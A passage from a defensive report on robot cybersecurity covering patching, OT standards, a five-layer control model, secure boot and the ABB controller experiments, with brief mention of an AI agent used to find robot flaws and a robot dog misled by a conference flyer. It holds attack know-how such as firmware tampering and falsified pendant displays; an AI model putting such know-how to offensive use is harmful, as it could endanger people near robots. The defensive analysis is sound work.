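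Some makers patch much faster. SharkNinja fixed a permissions error that had let one robot vacuum send commands to others. It made the change in its cloud service, so owners didn't have to install anything. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud before Laflamme published, and released new firmware five days after publication. By contrast, the maker of the Hypershell exoskeleton told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was not accepting reports of flaws from outside researchers. Late patching is therefore partly a business decision. It is reasonable to assume late patching for a factory arm that can't easily stop work, but makers of connected home robots have little excuse for it.

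### Five familiar controls on a robot

Account lockout blocks an account after several wrong passwords. On an office computer, this stops an attacker from guessing passwords, though users occasionally lock themselves out and have to call the help desk. On a robot, an attacker could deliberately enter wrong passwords to lock out the operator when the operator needs to take control. A robot can instead slow down repeated attempts and alert someone, and reserve full lockout for functions that can wait, such as changing the settings. The emergency stop should not require a login.

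Antivirus scanning sometimes makes heavy use of the processor, memory and disk. Li and colleagues did not test antivirus software, but they found that even a low-priority program could disturb a control task by competing for the cache or the disk, so a scan might too. Robots that store their software on SD cards were particularly vulnerable to disk interference. An owner could schedule scans for when the robot is charging. Because a robot runs a fairly stable set of programs, it may be better to allow only those programs to start. The small processors on motor boards generally can't run a scanner, so their firmware itself needs protection.

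Automatic updates are a good default for a laptop, which can restart overnight. A robot shouldn't restart while it is carrying a tray or helping someone walk, and an update may change how it moves. It should wait until it is parked and unloaded, confirm who sent the update, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails. In risky settings, somebody should test the new version's stopping distance before the whole fleet receives it. These precautions leave any flaw the update fixes open for longer, so the owner may have to restrict the robot's network access or speed until the update is installed.

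Isolating a machine means disconnecting it from the network so that an intruder can't use it or reach other computers. But a remotely operated robot loses its operator when it loses its connection, and a fleet robot may lose the service that keeps it out of other robots' way. Isolation is safe only if the robot can put down its load and reach a safe state on its own. Isolation also doesn't stop malicious software already on board.

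Encryption prevents outsiders from reading messages and, combined with authentication, reveals whether anyone has changed them. It adds some processing time, which matters most in fast control loops. It also doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* points out that a manoeuvre that was safe when the operator ordered it may be dangerous when the robot repeats it somewhere else. Banks have the same problem with repeated payment orders and solve it by giving each order a unique number. A robot also needs to check a command's age, because an instruction to step forward may be correct when sent but wrong half a second later, even if it arrives only once.

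### What operational technology security already covers

Many of these differences also separate conventional IT from operational technology (OT), such as the control systems in a chemical plant. NIST's handbook on OT security, SP 800-82 (Stouffer et al.), puts human safety first, treats delay as a possible failure, and warns that a password prompt must not get in the way of an emergency action. According to the handbook, OT components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for typical IT, and operators must test patches before installing them.

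IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial automation, includes requirements that address some of these concerns. It requires designers to divide a system into zones whose parts have similar security needs and to control the connections between zones. On the MiR-100 transport robot, this would have separated the Wi-Fi hotspot from the safety computer. IEC 62443 also already addresses the lockout problem by forbidding even temporary locks on accounts that people need for essential functions.

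| | Conventional IT | OT | Robots among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Data and services | Human safety and continuous operation | Safety of people nearby, many of them untrained |
| Delay | Usually tolerable | Often intolerable | Intolerable in fast loops, tolerable in planning |
| Response to an attack | Disconnect or restart | Keep running, or go to a predetermined state | Depends on posture, load and who is nearby |
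| Physical access | Offices and locked rooms | Mostly restricted sites | Homes, hospital wards, streets |
| Main inputs | Messages and files | Sensors in known positions | Images, speech and touch from anyone |
| Updates | Frequent | Infrequent, after testing | Frequent for some home robots, rare for many factory arms |

OT security therefore covers injury, deadlines and late patching well, and partly covers the problem of powering off. IEC 62443 requires equipment to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation, for example by switching an output off, holding its last value, or setting it to a fixed value. Any of these may suit a valve, but none would bring a walking robot safely to the ground, because the robot has to keep sensing and correcting its balance until it has sat down.

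Unlike most operational technology (OT), some robots move through places their owner doesn't control, among untrained people, and act on whatever those people put in front of their sensors. Some OT, such as a railway, has one or two of these features, but a humanoid robot in a shopping centre has them all. A factory arm behind a fence has almost none, so a competent OT security team probably needs few new ideas to protect it.

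### Most known robot flaws are ordinary

The main objection to special controls for robots is that robots mostly fail in the same ways as other computers. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a 2019 discussion on the ROS forum, a member named Joe saw no good reason for roboticists to "strike out on our own". Joe argued that ROS is just a set of packages on top of an operating system, and that people should report its flaws through the same channels as flaws in other software. Joe's group had reported three flaws that way that year, all familiar programming errors in which a program mishandles the size of a number or a piece of data.

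Figures from December 2026 largely support Joe. Of the 255 robot-specific records in the new database, 167 (65.5%) describe vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or relying on any action by the user. The usual remedy is to require a login, a control that comes from conventional IT. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found basic authentication failures in all three robots they examined.

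A count of known flaws is limited evidence, however, because researchers tend to find what their tools look for, and most of those tools come from IT. Timing errors, for example, made up only about 0.5% to 2% of the reported bugs in the robotics projects that Li and colleagues studied, yet they caused the collisions in the team's experiments. A count also gives the same weight to a leaked serial number and a disabled safety scanner. Joe's argument is about where to report flaws. General databases may contain too little information about what a flaw lets a robot do, but a robotics group can add that information to an ordinary CVE record.

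Makers should follow the objection when deciding what to fix first. A maker that hasn't yet put a login on its robot's control interface should do that before spending money on defences against misleading flyers. The fact that the machine is a robot matters more to how the maker adds the login, because the login must not delay the control loop or lock out the person who needs to stop the machine.

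### When attackers no longer need expertise

The obscurity of their products has given robot makers some protection. An attacker needed to understand robot middleware, firmware and wireless protocols, and few people understood all three. In their March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how much of an attacker's work an AI agent could do. They gave the agent, called CAI, only the product names of a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner. It searched for ways to connect to each robot and tested them for weaknesses, while human operators guided it and stepped in when a test might affect a maker's cloud service.

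The assessments revealed 38 flaws: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The researchers rated 30 of them critical or high in severity. The work took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts.

The comparison calls for caution because the lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and they say the times are approximate and not controlled measurements. They identified two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading code, without a working test. The paper's abstract says the flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 33 hours. An independent human team also examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. The figures suggest that AI made the work roughly five times faster, which is a large gain but much smaller than the abstract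 implies.

The study also did not directly test the claim that anyone with access to such tools can now attack a robot. To test it, the researchers would have had to give CAI to novices and compare their results with those of experts. The claim is still plausible because so many of the flaws were basic. Once a tool has found an interface that requires no password, using that interface takes little skill.

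AI models have also kept improving at finding bugs. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic showed its Claude models finding 11 of 21 known historical bugs in ordinary software without any hints. Robot makers can use the same tools before they sell a product, and have an advantage over outsiders because they hold the source code and design documents. But faster searches help a robot's owner only if the maker fixes the bugs they find. A robot that will be in service for ten years needs controls that still work when the attacker knows exactly how it was built.

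## The five-layer control model

A robot maker choosing controls needs a way to check that it hasn't overlooked part of the machine. In 2022, Haskard and colleagues proposed five control layers for this purpose: the physical robotic host, robotic system firmware, the Robot Operating System, robotic networks and the human-robot interface. Their paper's section headings use "hardware" instead of "host" and "interaction" instead of "interface", apparently with the same meaning.

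### The layers and their controls

Haskard and colleagues say little about the boundaries between layers, so an example helps. In MABEL, the two-armed research robot, the physical host consists of the frame, motors, cameras, circuit boards and sockets. The firmware is the software on the two motor boards, and the Robot Operating System layer includes the messaging software on the main computer. The networks are the Wi-Fi hotspot, the Ethernet cable and probably the CAN bus. The human-robot interface consists of the headset and the phone app.

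For the physical host, Haskard and colleagues suggest NIST's physical and environmental protection controls, which cover matters such as access to computer rooms, emergency power and fire protection. These controls suit a factory arm in a locked cell, but a robot that drives through a shopping centre operates outside a protected room. Haskard and colleagues also cite *Robotics Cyber Security*, a longer survey by Yaacoub, Noura and colleagues that underlies much of their model and lists more specialised hardware protections, such as fingerprinting chips.

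For firmware, they recommend regular updates, a more standardised operating system and the secure coding practices in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. They also list code authentication, in which the robot checks a digital signature before accepting new software. They leave open whether robot firmware can support this, and cite a warning that cryptography can slow a real-time system. But a robot can check the signature when it installs an update or starts up, before any motor moves.

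Haskard and colleagues give no specific control for the Robot Operating System (ROS) layer. Instead, they describe a 2020 experiment in which Teixeira, Maurell and Drews breached the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system running on ROS. Haskard and colleagues recommend that researchers keep attacking robots and develop new controls from what they find.

For networks, Haskard and colleagues name TLS and DTLS, two protocols that encrypt messages and can confirm who is at the other end. One research team built both into the core of ROS, and could then also set which programs were allowed to publish or receive particular data. Haskard and colleagues do not mention that the team left the ROS master unsecured, a limitation that Yaacoub and colleagues report. The master was the program that told nodes in the original ROS where to find one another, and ROS 2 does not have one.

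This control also shows how much the layers overlap, since it protects network traffic but sits inside ROS. A maker can list it under either layer, as long as somebody is responsible for it. If one team looks after the network and another the middleware, each may assume the other has set up the control.

Haskard and colleagues don't list any security controls for the human-robot interface. They instead discuss trust, which they note is much harder to measure than data accuracy. A robot maker would need another source to decide how operators should log in or who should be able to stop the robot.

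### Controls at every handover

The most useful part of the model is its rule that controls should go "into and across each information transaction interface", meaning every point where one part of the system passes information to another.

One of MABEL's commands passes through several such points. When the operator's headset connects, the robot can check who is using it. When a command arrives over the network, the main computer can check that it is recent and unaltered. The middleware can check whether the sending program has permission to move the arm, and the firmware can block a movement beyond the joint's limits. Sensor readings travel back along much of the same path and also need protection, because a false reading can lead to a dangerous movement just as a false command can.

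Controls are needed across layers as well as within them because intruders move between layers. On the MiR-100 transport robot, better passwords for the Wi-Fi hotspot and the safety computer would each have been a control within one layer. The robot also lacked a barrier between the two, which would have been a control across layers and could still have helped if someone had stolen a password.

Haskard and colleagues say controls should treat assessed risks, rather than cover every possibility at every interface. For the assessment, they point to Yaacoub and colleagues' Robotic Risk Assessment, which rates each attack's likelihood and impact, its effect on confidentiality, integrity, availability and authentication, and the system's exposure with full, partial or no protection. Radio jamming, for example, has a high likelihood and a "damaging" impact. Exposure is high for an unprotected robot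 and low for a protected one, and the suggested countermeasure is to change radio frequency.

Yaacoub and colleagues rate each attack once for robots in general, although jamming that is a nuisance on a vacuum cleaner could be fatal on a remotely operated surgical robot. They also have no separate rating for injury, so an assessor could follow their method and never record whether an attack might make the robot hit someone. Anyone using the method for secure robotics should add that question.

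Controls must meet two further conditions. They must be technically and economically feasible, and the owner must be able to maintain them. They must also leave legitimate activities and system functions "uninhibited", especially when human safety is at stake or someone is restoring the robot to service. For example, if an owner responds to an attack by blocking all remote access, and the only technician who can reinstall the software works in another city, the block keeps the robot out of service.

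### Govern, protect, detect and respond

The layers tell a maker where to put controls. For the kinds of work involved, Haskard and colleagues use four activities from the Australian Signals Directorate's security manual. They cite the edition of June 2022. The Information Security Manual's *Cyber Security Principles* (2023), published nine months later, has the same four:

- **Govern** means identifying and managing security risks. For a robot, this includes deciding who may accept the risk of using it near people.
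- **Protect** means putting controls in place to reduce those risks, such as encrypting commands or locking a cover over a USB port.
- **Detect** means noticing security events and working out which of them are incidents. A failed login is an event, but it may only be a mistyped password.
- **Respond** means dealing with an incident and recovering from it.

Protection accounts for 14 of the 2023 edition's 24 principles, compared with two for detection and three for response. Incident response also seems to get little attention in robotics research, since Haskard and colleagues describe it as under-studied.

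The directorate has since expanded the scheme from four activities to six. The manual's *Cybersecurity principles* of March 2025 list "identify" as a fifth activity, and by the September 2025 edition "recover" was separate from "respond". The Information security manual's *Cyber security principles* (2026), updated in September, keep these six, now called functions, and contain 49 principles. "Govern" now refers to building a strong security culture, while identifying risks has its own function. A maker that combines the old four headings with the new definitions could therefore leave out risk assessment.

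The manual's *March 2026 changes* (2026) introduced several principles especially relevant to robots. One is that controls must not compromise human, physical or environmental safety, which is close to the condition that Haskard and colleagues set in 2022. Another is that owners of old systems that can't meet current requirements should add compensating controls and monitor the systems more closely until they can replace them. This is sensible advice for a factory arm that no longer receives updates. Boards of directors also become accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision.

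A fourth addition is harder to apply. It calls for isolating operational technology (OT) from information technology (IT) both logically and physically, with only authorised, controlled and monitored paths between them. A power station can house the two in different buildings, but in MABEL they share a chassis, and the robot can't work unless the main computer sends commands to the motor boards. The realistic way to follow the principle is to treat the Ethernet cable between the computer and the boards as the controlled path, and to restrict and monitor what it carries.

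The four activities in the 2023 edition are still adequate for a small robot maker. They include listing systems, under "govern", and recovery, under "respond". The main argument for the 2026 edition is that recovery is easily neglected when it shares a heading with another activity. Under the 2026 edition, organisations should verify that a system is secure before they resume normal business. For a robot, that check should include whether it still stops when someone steps in front of it.

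### A grid of twenty cells

Haskard and colleagues present the five layers and the four activities separately. Combining them gives a grid of twenty cells, each of which asks what the maker or owner is doing about one activity at one layer. The grid is an interpretation of their paper and does not appear in it. For a robot like MABEL, the row for networks might look like this:

| Layer | Govern | Protect | Detect | Respond |
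|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic networks | Name one person who decides which connections the robot may have, and record the risks of each | Encrypt and authenticate the operator's commands, and restrict what can pass from the Wi-Fi hotspot to the motor boards | Log each new device, and alert someone when commands come from an unfamiliar one | Bring the robot to a safe state, close the affected connection, replace its keys, and test the robot before reconnecting it |

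The order of the steps in the last cell matters because closing the connection first could cut off a remote operator while the arms are holding something heavy.

A grid like this shows where effort is uneven. A maker may list many controls under "protect" and then find that it cannot detect an intruder at any layer. But a filled cell proves little, since a maker can write "We log connections" in the detection cell even if nobody reads the log.

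The 2023 edition of the manual defined five levels of maturity, from "incomplete" to "optimising", which an assessor could have used to grade such answers in each cell. But the levels describe how consistently an organisation applies the principles, so a maker that applied a weak control to every robot it sold might still have scored well. The directorate withdrew the maturity model in 2025, according to the manual's *June 2025 changes* (2025).

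The grid also loses the original model's rule about interfaces, which applies where layers meet, because each row describes only one layer. The missing barrier on the MiR-100 could go in the network row or the firmware row, and a careless assessor might put it in neither. One remedy is to record who is responsible for the connection between each pair of layers that exchange information. The 2026 principles similarly call for a record of how systems depend on one another and how the compromise of one could affect the rest.

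### Gaps in the model

The paper provides little evidence for the model. It is a nine-page survey with one figure and no experiment. Haskard and colleagues did not apply the five layers to a robot or test whether engineers who use them find more flaws than engineers who don't. The page headers still carry the placeholder conference name from the publisher's template, which suggests the paper is an early draft.

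Much of the content consists of questions for later research, with at least one for every layer. If the twenty cells were filled from the paper alone, several would contain only a call for more studies. One open question is whether an attack that changes a robot's firmware may increase the risk to people. Zhu and colleagues had in effect already answered it in 2021, when they described an altered safety program on the MiR-100.

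The missing layers are a more serious problem. Haskard and colleagues set out to cover embodied AI as well as robots, but their five-layer model has no separate layer for the learned model that chooses the robot's movements. VicOne's robot dog raised its fists at a conference flyer, and it could have done so even with its body, firmware, middleware and network all in perfect order. The flyer might count as part of the human-robot interface, since a person put it there, but that layer's usual controls, such as logins, would not have helped.

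The paper's age is only a partial excuse. Vision-language-action (VLA) models were not yet common in 2022, but attacks on image recognition were well known. Yaacoub and colleagues' survey, the five-layer model's main source, already listed malicious changes that affect an AI's ability to distinguish images.

The model also has no layer for sensing. A camera or LiDAR is part of the physical host, so a tamper seal on its casing fits in that layer. But stray laser light can falsify a distance reading without damaging the casing or altering any software. Surve and colleagues' scheme for humanoids avoids this problem by giving sensing and perception their own layer.

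The cloud is the strangest omission, because the recommended risk assessment includes it. Yaacoub and colleagues rate attacks on five parts of a robot system, one of which is cloud services. A maker could therefore identify a serious risk in its cloud service and then find no layer in which to treat it. The network layer, the obvious place for such a risk, doesn't work well for a case like Eiliko, the companion robot whose cloud service lacked access control. Encrypting the connection would not have stopped the service from sending the wrong person's records.

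Naming a layer after the Robot Operating System (ROS) also causes problems. Many robots don't use ROS, and even the Panda research arm ran without it in Langella and colleagues' timing tests. Newcomers may also think the layer covers the robot's actual operating system, which is usually Linux. The model doesn't make clear where the operating system belongs, although an intruder who controls it can generally control everything that runs on it. Calling the layer "middleware" would fix the name, and adding the operating system to the layer's description would make clear where it belongs.

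Haskard and colleagues can reply that they never offered a finished standard, since their abstract calls the layers "a crucial starting point for consideration by practitioners". That is a fair answer to the complaint about experiments, because a checklist can be useful before anyone has measured its benefits. The reply is weaker on the missing layers, because a checklist is mainly meant to stop people from forgetting things, and a maker that relied on this one could forget its cloud service.

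Haskard and Herath seem to have stopped using the five-layer model. The abstract of their 2025 survey doesn't mention the layers and presents a different model, for evaluating a robot's performance. The 2026 workshop plan by Morgan and colleagues, including Herath, uses a framework called HEARS (human-centred, ethical, assured, responsible and secure). HEARS lists qualities a robot should have, so it doesn't replace the layers, which list places to put controls.

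The five layers are still a reasonable first check for ordinary flaws. A maker that examined each layer and every connection between them should have found the default passwords on the MiR-100 and the unauthenticated Bluetooth commands on the HOBOT window cleaner. If a robot has a learned model or a cloud account, its maker needs to add a row for each, and preferably one for sensing, for the grid to cover the whole machine.

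## Controls on hardware and firmware

Hardware and firmware are the two lowest of the five layers, and a maker has to protect them together. In MABEL, the main computer checks each movement against joint and speed limits before it sends targets to the motor boards. An intruder who replaced the firmware on those boards could bypass all these checks. Anyone who can open the robot and reach the boards may be able to replace their firmware, so firmware protection depends partly on the hardware.

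### Ports, seals and keys

Engineers use debug ports to load software onto a new circuit board and to read its memory when something goes wrong. If the maker leaves a port open, anyone with the right cable gets the same access. The maker can disable the port permanently by blowing a fuse inside the chip, or require a cryptographic key to open it. Disabling it permanently is simpler and leaves no key to steal, but it makes a returned robot harder to diagnose.

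Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened a device, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalogue of controls, gives hard-to-copy labels and verifiable serial numbers as examples. A seal on a hospital robot is useful only if someone is assigned to check whether it has been broken.

A robot should store the secret key that identifies it to the maker's cloud in a protected part of a chip that can use the key without releasing it. The public key that the robot uses to check new software need not be secret, but nobody should be able to replace it, because an intruder who substituted their own key could make the robot accept their software.

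Each robot should have its own secret key. If all robots of a model share one key, anyone who buys one robot and extracts the key can use it against all the others. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own keys, while Unitree's robots have had credential flaws that affected whole fleets.

### Stops that work without the main computer

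In the simplest emergency stop, a button opens an electrical circuit, a relay releases, and the motors lose power. No software is involved, so altered firmware can't prevent the stop. The IRC5, a widely used controller for ABB's industrial arms, has a stop of this kind. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues) describes its safety board as mostly relays and simple circuits that the user can't reprogram. The stop button on the operator's handheld pendant is wired to that board, as is the dead-man switch, which the operator has to keep pressed while controlling the arm manually.

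Some makers have put the emergency stop in software or on a wireless pendant. Quarta and colleagues warn that an attacker who can interfere with the stop messages could halt the robot or, worse, keep the operator from halting it. A designer can make a wireless stop safer by having the robot stop whenever a regular "all is well" signal fails to arrive, though the robot will then also stop whenever the radio link drops out.

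A wired button helps only if somebody notices the danger in time to press it, and its relay can cut the power but can't slow an arm down when a person comes near. Many robots therefore also have an independent safety controller, a small computer that monitors speed or distance and stops the motors when a limit is exceeded. But the safety controller runs its own firmware, which an attacker can alter, as the demonstration on the MiR-100 transport robot showed.

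### Secure boot, step by step

Secure boot makes a robot run only firmware that its maker has approved. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the firmware, called a hash, and signs it with a private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If someone changes even one bit of the firmware, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

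A typical start-up has four steps:

1. The processor runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite. This program reads the root key, a public key (or its fingerprint) that the maker fixed in the chip.
2. The program uses the root key to check the signature on the bootloader, which is the software that loads everything else.
3. The bootloader checks the next stage, such as the operating system or the motor firmware, before starting it. That stage checks the one after it, and so on.
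4. If a signature doesn't fit, the robot refuses to run the code. It keeps the motors off and either loads a protected backup copy or waits for a technician.

In NIST's catalogue, SI-7(9) calls for verification of the boot process and SI-7(10) for protection of the boot firmware. Both leave the details to the organisation. Aerospace Corporation's *SI-7(9)*, a set of requirements for spacecraft, is more specific. It requires that the root key be loadable only once and that, after a failed check, the spacecraft enter a recovery routine without using the failed data. Spacecraft are an imperfect comparison for robots, but many robots also work where no technician is at hand.

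Refusing to run altered code protects people but can leave a robot unavailable. An attacker who can damage its firmware can put it out of service without forging a signature. Such an attack might disable a system until the original manufacturer reprograms it, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a NIST draft finalized in 2018. The guidelines therefore combine protection with detection and recovery. They cover PCs, servers and network equipment, though Regenscheid expected them to suit other systems too.

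The signature checks don't slow the control loop, but they lengthen a restart, which matters if the robot restarts in the middle of a task. For example, a robot arm carrying a heavy part needs brakes that hold its joints until the last check is done.

### Signed updates and SI-7(15)

A robot that uses signed updates stores each download in spare memory and replaces the old firmware only after verifying the signature and confirming that the update is for its model. If it relied on secure boot alone, it would detect a bad update only after overwriting the good firmware.

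An old firmware release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the robot stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and rejects any release below it.

Rollback protection conflicts with keeping the previous firmware version in case the new one fails. The maker can do both by raising the minimum allowed version only after the new one has run properly and passed a test of the robot's stopping distance. This trial period should be short, because an attacker can still go back to the flawed version until it ends.

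Haskard and colleagues' recommendation of code authentication corresponds to control SI-7(15) in NIST's catalogue, which requires an organisation to use cryptography to authenticate software or firmware components "prior to installation". The organisation chooses which components to list, and this is a weakness for robots because a maker could list the main computer's software, leave out the motor boards and the LiDAR, and still satisfy the control. NIST (2025) did not include SI-7(15) among the controls it planned to revise that year, although the revision aimed to make updates more secure and reliable.

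SI-7(15) also applies only to installation. If someone writes altered code directly to a memory chip through a debug port, no installation check runs, and the robot needs secure boot to catch the change at the next start. Aerospace Corporation's *SI-7(15)* closes both gaps for spacecraft by requiring a signature check on anything that enters executable memory, both at start-up and during updates. A robot maker could adopt that rule almost word for word.

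Under the catalogue's SI-7(5), the system responds automatically when a check finds an unauthorised change, and the organisation chooses whether it shuts down, restarts or does something else. Any of these may be suitable for an office server, but a robot that detects altered files while it is moving should first go to its safe state.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature confirms where code came from, but the code may still be harmful. If a thief obtains the maker's private signing key, every robot that trusts the key will accept the thief's firmware. The maker then needs a way to cancel the key, which is difficult if the matching public key is permanently stored in each chip. As a precaution, makers commonly keep the root private key offline and use it only to approve secondary keys, which sign the updates. The maker can replace a stolen secondary key by sending an update.

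Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, note that a dishonest or compromised supplier can have the same effect without stealing anything. If the supplier inserts malicious code before the maker signs the firmware, the firmware passes every check. Rejecting unsigned code therefore stops only code added after signing, although the Aerospace Corporation promises in its guidance that this control removes a whole class of supply-chain threats.

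Hallyburton and Pajic tested how much harm altered sensor firmware could do. With technical help from the sensor's vendor, they put dormant code inside a LiDAR and activated it with a light signal. This worked from 300 feet away and when a vehicle carrying the sensor drove past at 35 miles per hour. On an autonomous vehicle running its normal production software, the code caused an emergency stop, an aborted mission and, by hiding an obstacle, a collision. The vehicle's cameras, which were working properly, did not prevent the collision.

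The experiment is good evidence of the harm such code can do, but because the vendor helped, it is weak evidence of how easily a criminal could get the code into a sensor. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that this is feasible because an autonomous vehicle's main computer typically has secure boot, while its sensors may not. Signatures also often leave out calibration tables and settings, which affect a sensor's output as much as its program does.

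One recommended control is runtime attestation, in which a sensor gives another computer cryptographic evidence of the code it is running. This would expose firmware that differs from the approved version, but not malicious code in the approved version itself.

Signature checks don't detect programming errors in genuine firmware. An intruder may be able to use such an error to take over the program while it runs, without altering the signed copy. Restarting the robot removes the intruder, but they can use the same error to get back in. Signing therefore has to be combined with code review and prompt patching.

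### The ABB experiment

In 2017, Quarta and colleagues tested what an attacker could do to a real industrial robot. They knew of no earlier systematic study of the security of industrial robot controllers. They used an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed arm that carries up to 6 kilograms, with an IRC5 controller and a touchscreen pendant. The robot stood in a cage, and the whole installation cost about $75,000.

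The controller contains a main computer, which plans movements, and an axis computer, which drives the motors. Whenever the controller started, the axis computer and the pendant downloaded their firmware from the main computer without checking that it was authentic. The firmware images had no signatures, so anyone who controlled the main computer could also take over the axis computer and the pendant.

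Several other missing controls made the main computer easy to take over. Flaws in its login system let an outsider bypass it. Some of its network services had memory errors, and nothing separated one program from another, so an intruder who got into one service controlled the whole computer. The files holding safety limits and motor settings were encrypted, but anyone with a copy of the firmware could work out the keys. The password file had even weaker protection. ABB told the team that this was by design, because the login system was meant more to prevent user mistakes than to keep attackers out.

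Quarta and colleagues altered one setting that governs how a robot arm's first joint corrects its position, then programmed the arm to move in a straight horizontal line. The arm strayed by less than 2 millimetres, which can be enough to ruin a part. An error that small is also hard to see, so a factory might ship weakened welds for some time before anyone noticed.

In the second test, the team replaced the pendant's software with a version that showed the motors off and the robot in manual mode while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who believed the screen could have walked into the cage. The wired stop button would still have worked, but the operator would have had no reason to press it until the arm moved.

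Quarta and colleagues did not carry out every attack they designed. For one meant to wreck the arm, they prepared the altered settings and showed them to a technician, who confirmed that the effect would be destructive. They also had no access to ABB's YuMi, an arm that works beside people without a cage, but they inferred from its software that an intruder could switch it between manual and automatic mode without touching a physical key. These two findings are less certain than those from the accuracy and display tests.

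ABB confirmed the flaws and published an advisory before the paper came out. The paper's main text reports that ABB had fixed most of the flaws and that some were hard to solve without breaking the start-up process, but an appendix states that ABB had patched or mitigated all of them. Both can be true if ABB reduced the risk from the start-up flaws without removing their cause.

Factories also have to install the fixes, and their owners often postpone updates for fear of downtime. Some flaws may never get a patch. When Alias Robotics later examined a compact version of the same controller, it asked one of ABB's suppliers to fix several flaws. The supplier replied that it had no patches and planned none because the product had reached end of life.

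Signing the firmware would have prevented the false display, but a factory robot also has to run programs that its owner writes. Quarta and colleagues suggest that the maker issue each customer a certificate, so that the customer can sign programs for its own robots but not for anyone else's. The robot could require signatures only in automatic mode, so programmers could still experiment in manual mode. Settings files would need signatures as well. The scheme is practical for a factory with an engineering department but probably too much work for a small workshop.

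### Firmware protection in robots on sale

Some robot makers still appear to leave firmware unprotected. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot popular with universities and hobbyists. Unprotected development ports let them copy all of its firmware and change it freely. Locked ports would have made copying and changing the firmware harder, and enforced secure boot would have kept the changed firmware from running. This was one of ten flaws they found, most of which were in the systems around the robot's AI model.

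*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a teardown of the Unitree G1, reports an unusual two-layer encryption system as well as critical vulnerabilities. Even with encryption, a robot still needs a signature or a similar check to verify who wrote a file.

Comparisons between makers are less reliable than these hands-on studies. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* compares six commercial platforms using only public documents and disclosed flaws, so a maker that protects its firmware well but doesn't publicise it may look careless. Surve and colleagues scored three humanoids (Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit) on a list of 35 defences, and the results ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. The scores cover areas from hardware to social interaction, so a robot could do well overall with poor firmware protection.

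This evidence doesn't show how common secure boot is in commercial robots. Both hands-on studies examined Unitree robots, which are cheap and easy for researchers to buy. A hospital or factory that needs to know should ask the maker for a demonstration in which an engineer tries to install an altered copy of the firmware on a test robot and checks whether the robot rejects it. Repeating the test with an old, unaltered version would check the rollback protection.

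### A safety controller that shares parts with the software it restrains

Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands during operation. Such a safeguard is much less useful if an attacker can disable it from the computer whose commands it is meant to block. Running the safety program on the same processor as everything else can create this weakness, though many makers would like to do so to save money, space and wiring.

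Running a safety program on a processor shared with other software is more dangerous than running it on separate hardware. On the ABB main computer, every program ran with full privileges, so an intruder could have rewritten a safety program as easily as any other. Modern chips can give a safety program its own core and protected memory. This helps protect it from an intruder in an ordinary application, but the programs may still share a cache, a clock and a reset line. Li and colleagues caused collisions by delaying tasks on a shared computer, without altering any of them. For a robot that could seriously injure someone, the final stop should therefore run on separate hardware.

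A separate safety controller may still get its updates through the main computer, provided it checks each signature itself with a root key stored in its own chip. An intruder on the main computer could then withhold an update, or install an old version if the safety controller lacked rollback protection, but could not install altered firmware. TechTarget similarly notes, in an explanation of NIST's firmware guidelines, that a hard-disk controller in an ordinary computer may need its own chain of trust, independent of the host's.

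In the ABB controller, the emergency stop was well protected because the relay-based safety board did not depend on the main computer's software. The axis computer was also a separate machine, but it accepted unsigned firmware from the main computer at every startup, which removed most of the benefit of separation.

The ordinary software and the safety firmware may also share a signing key, which is easy to overlook. Anyone who steals that key can sign replacements for both. A maker can use a separate key for the safety firmware and keep it offline, since safety updates should be rare. It can also require a technician to turn a physical switch on the robot before the safety controller accepts an update. The switch makes fleet-wide attacks much harder, but someone then has to visit every robot to fix a flaw in the safety firmware.

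A safety controller needs its own connection to the wheel sensors or scanners, as well as independent code. If it gets the robot's speed from the main computer it restrains, an intruder on that computer can report a falsely low speed. The sensors also need protected firmware. In Hallyburton and Pajic's collision test, a safety stop that relied on the same LiDAR would have missed the obstacle too.

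Walking robots are the hardest to stop safely because they can fall when their power is cut. To lower a humanoid safely, the safety controller would need a balance program, its own motion sensors and direct control of the leg motors. Such a controller is far more complex than a relay and therefore more likely to contain mistakes. A reasonable compromise is a small, signed program on separate hardware that can only sit the robot down, with a wired power cut as the last resort. Until the maker shows that this program works while an attacker controls the main computer, people should stay out of the area where the robot could fall.

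## Controls on middleware, networks and cloud accounts

A robot with genuine, signed firmware will still carry out a forged command unless something checks who sent it. The command may come from another program on the robot, a computer on the same network, a phone within Bluetooth range or the maker's cloud service.

### Why the first ROS trusted every program

In the first version of ROS, the master kept a directory of all nodes and the topics they used. According to Zhu and colleagues, each node registered with the master at startup, listing the topics it published or subscribed to. The master sent each subscriber a list of publishers, and the nodes then connected directly.

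The ROS master accepted every registration. Any program that could reach it over the network could publish wheel speeds or subscribe to the camera. The program could also list all the robot's nodes and topics, subscribe to settings changes, and tell a node to shut down. The shutdown call was useful for replacing a faulty node, but ROS allowed programs other than the master to make it.

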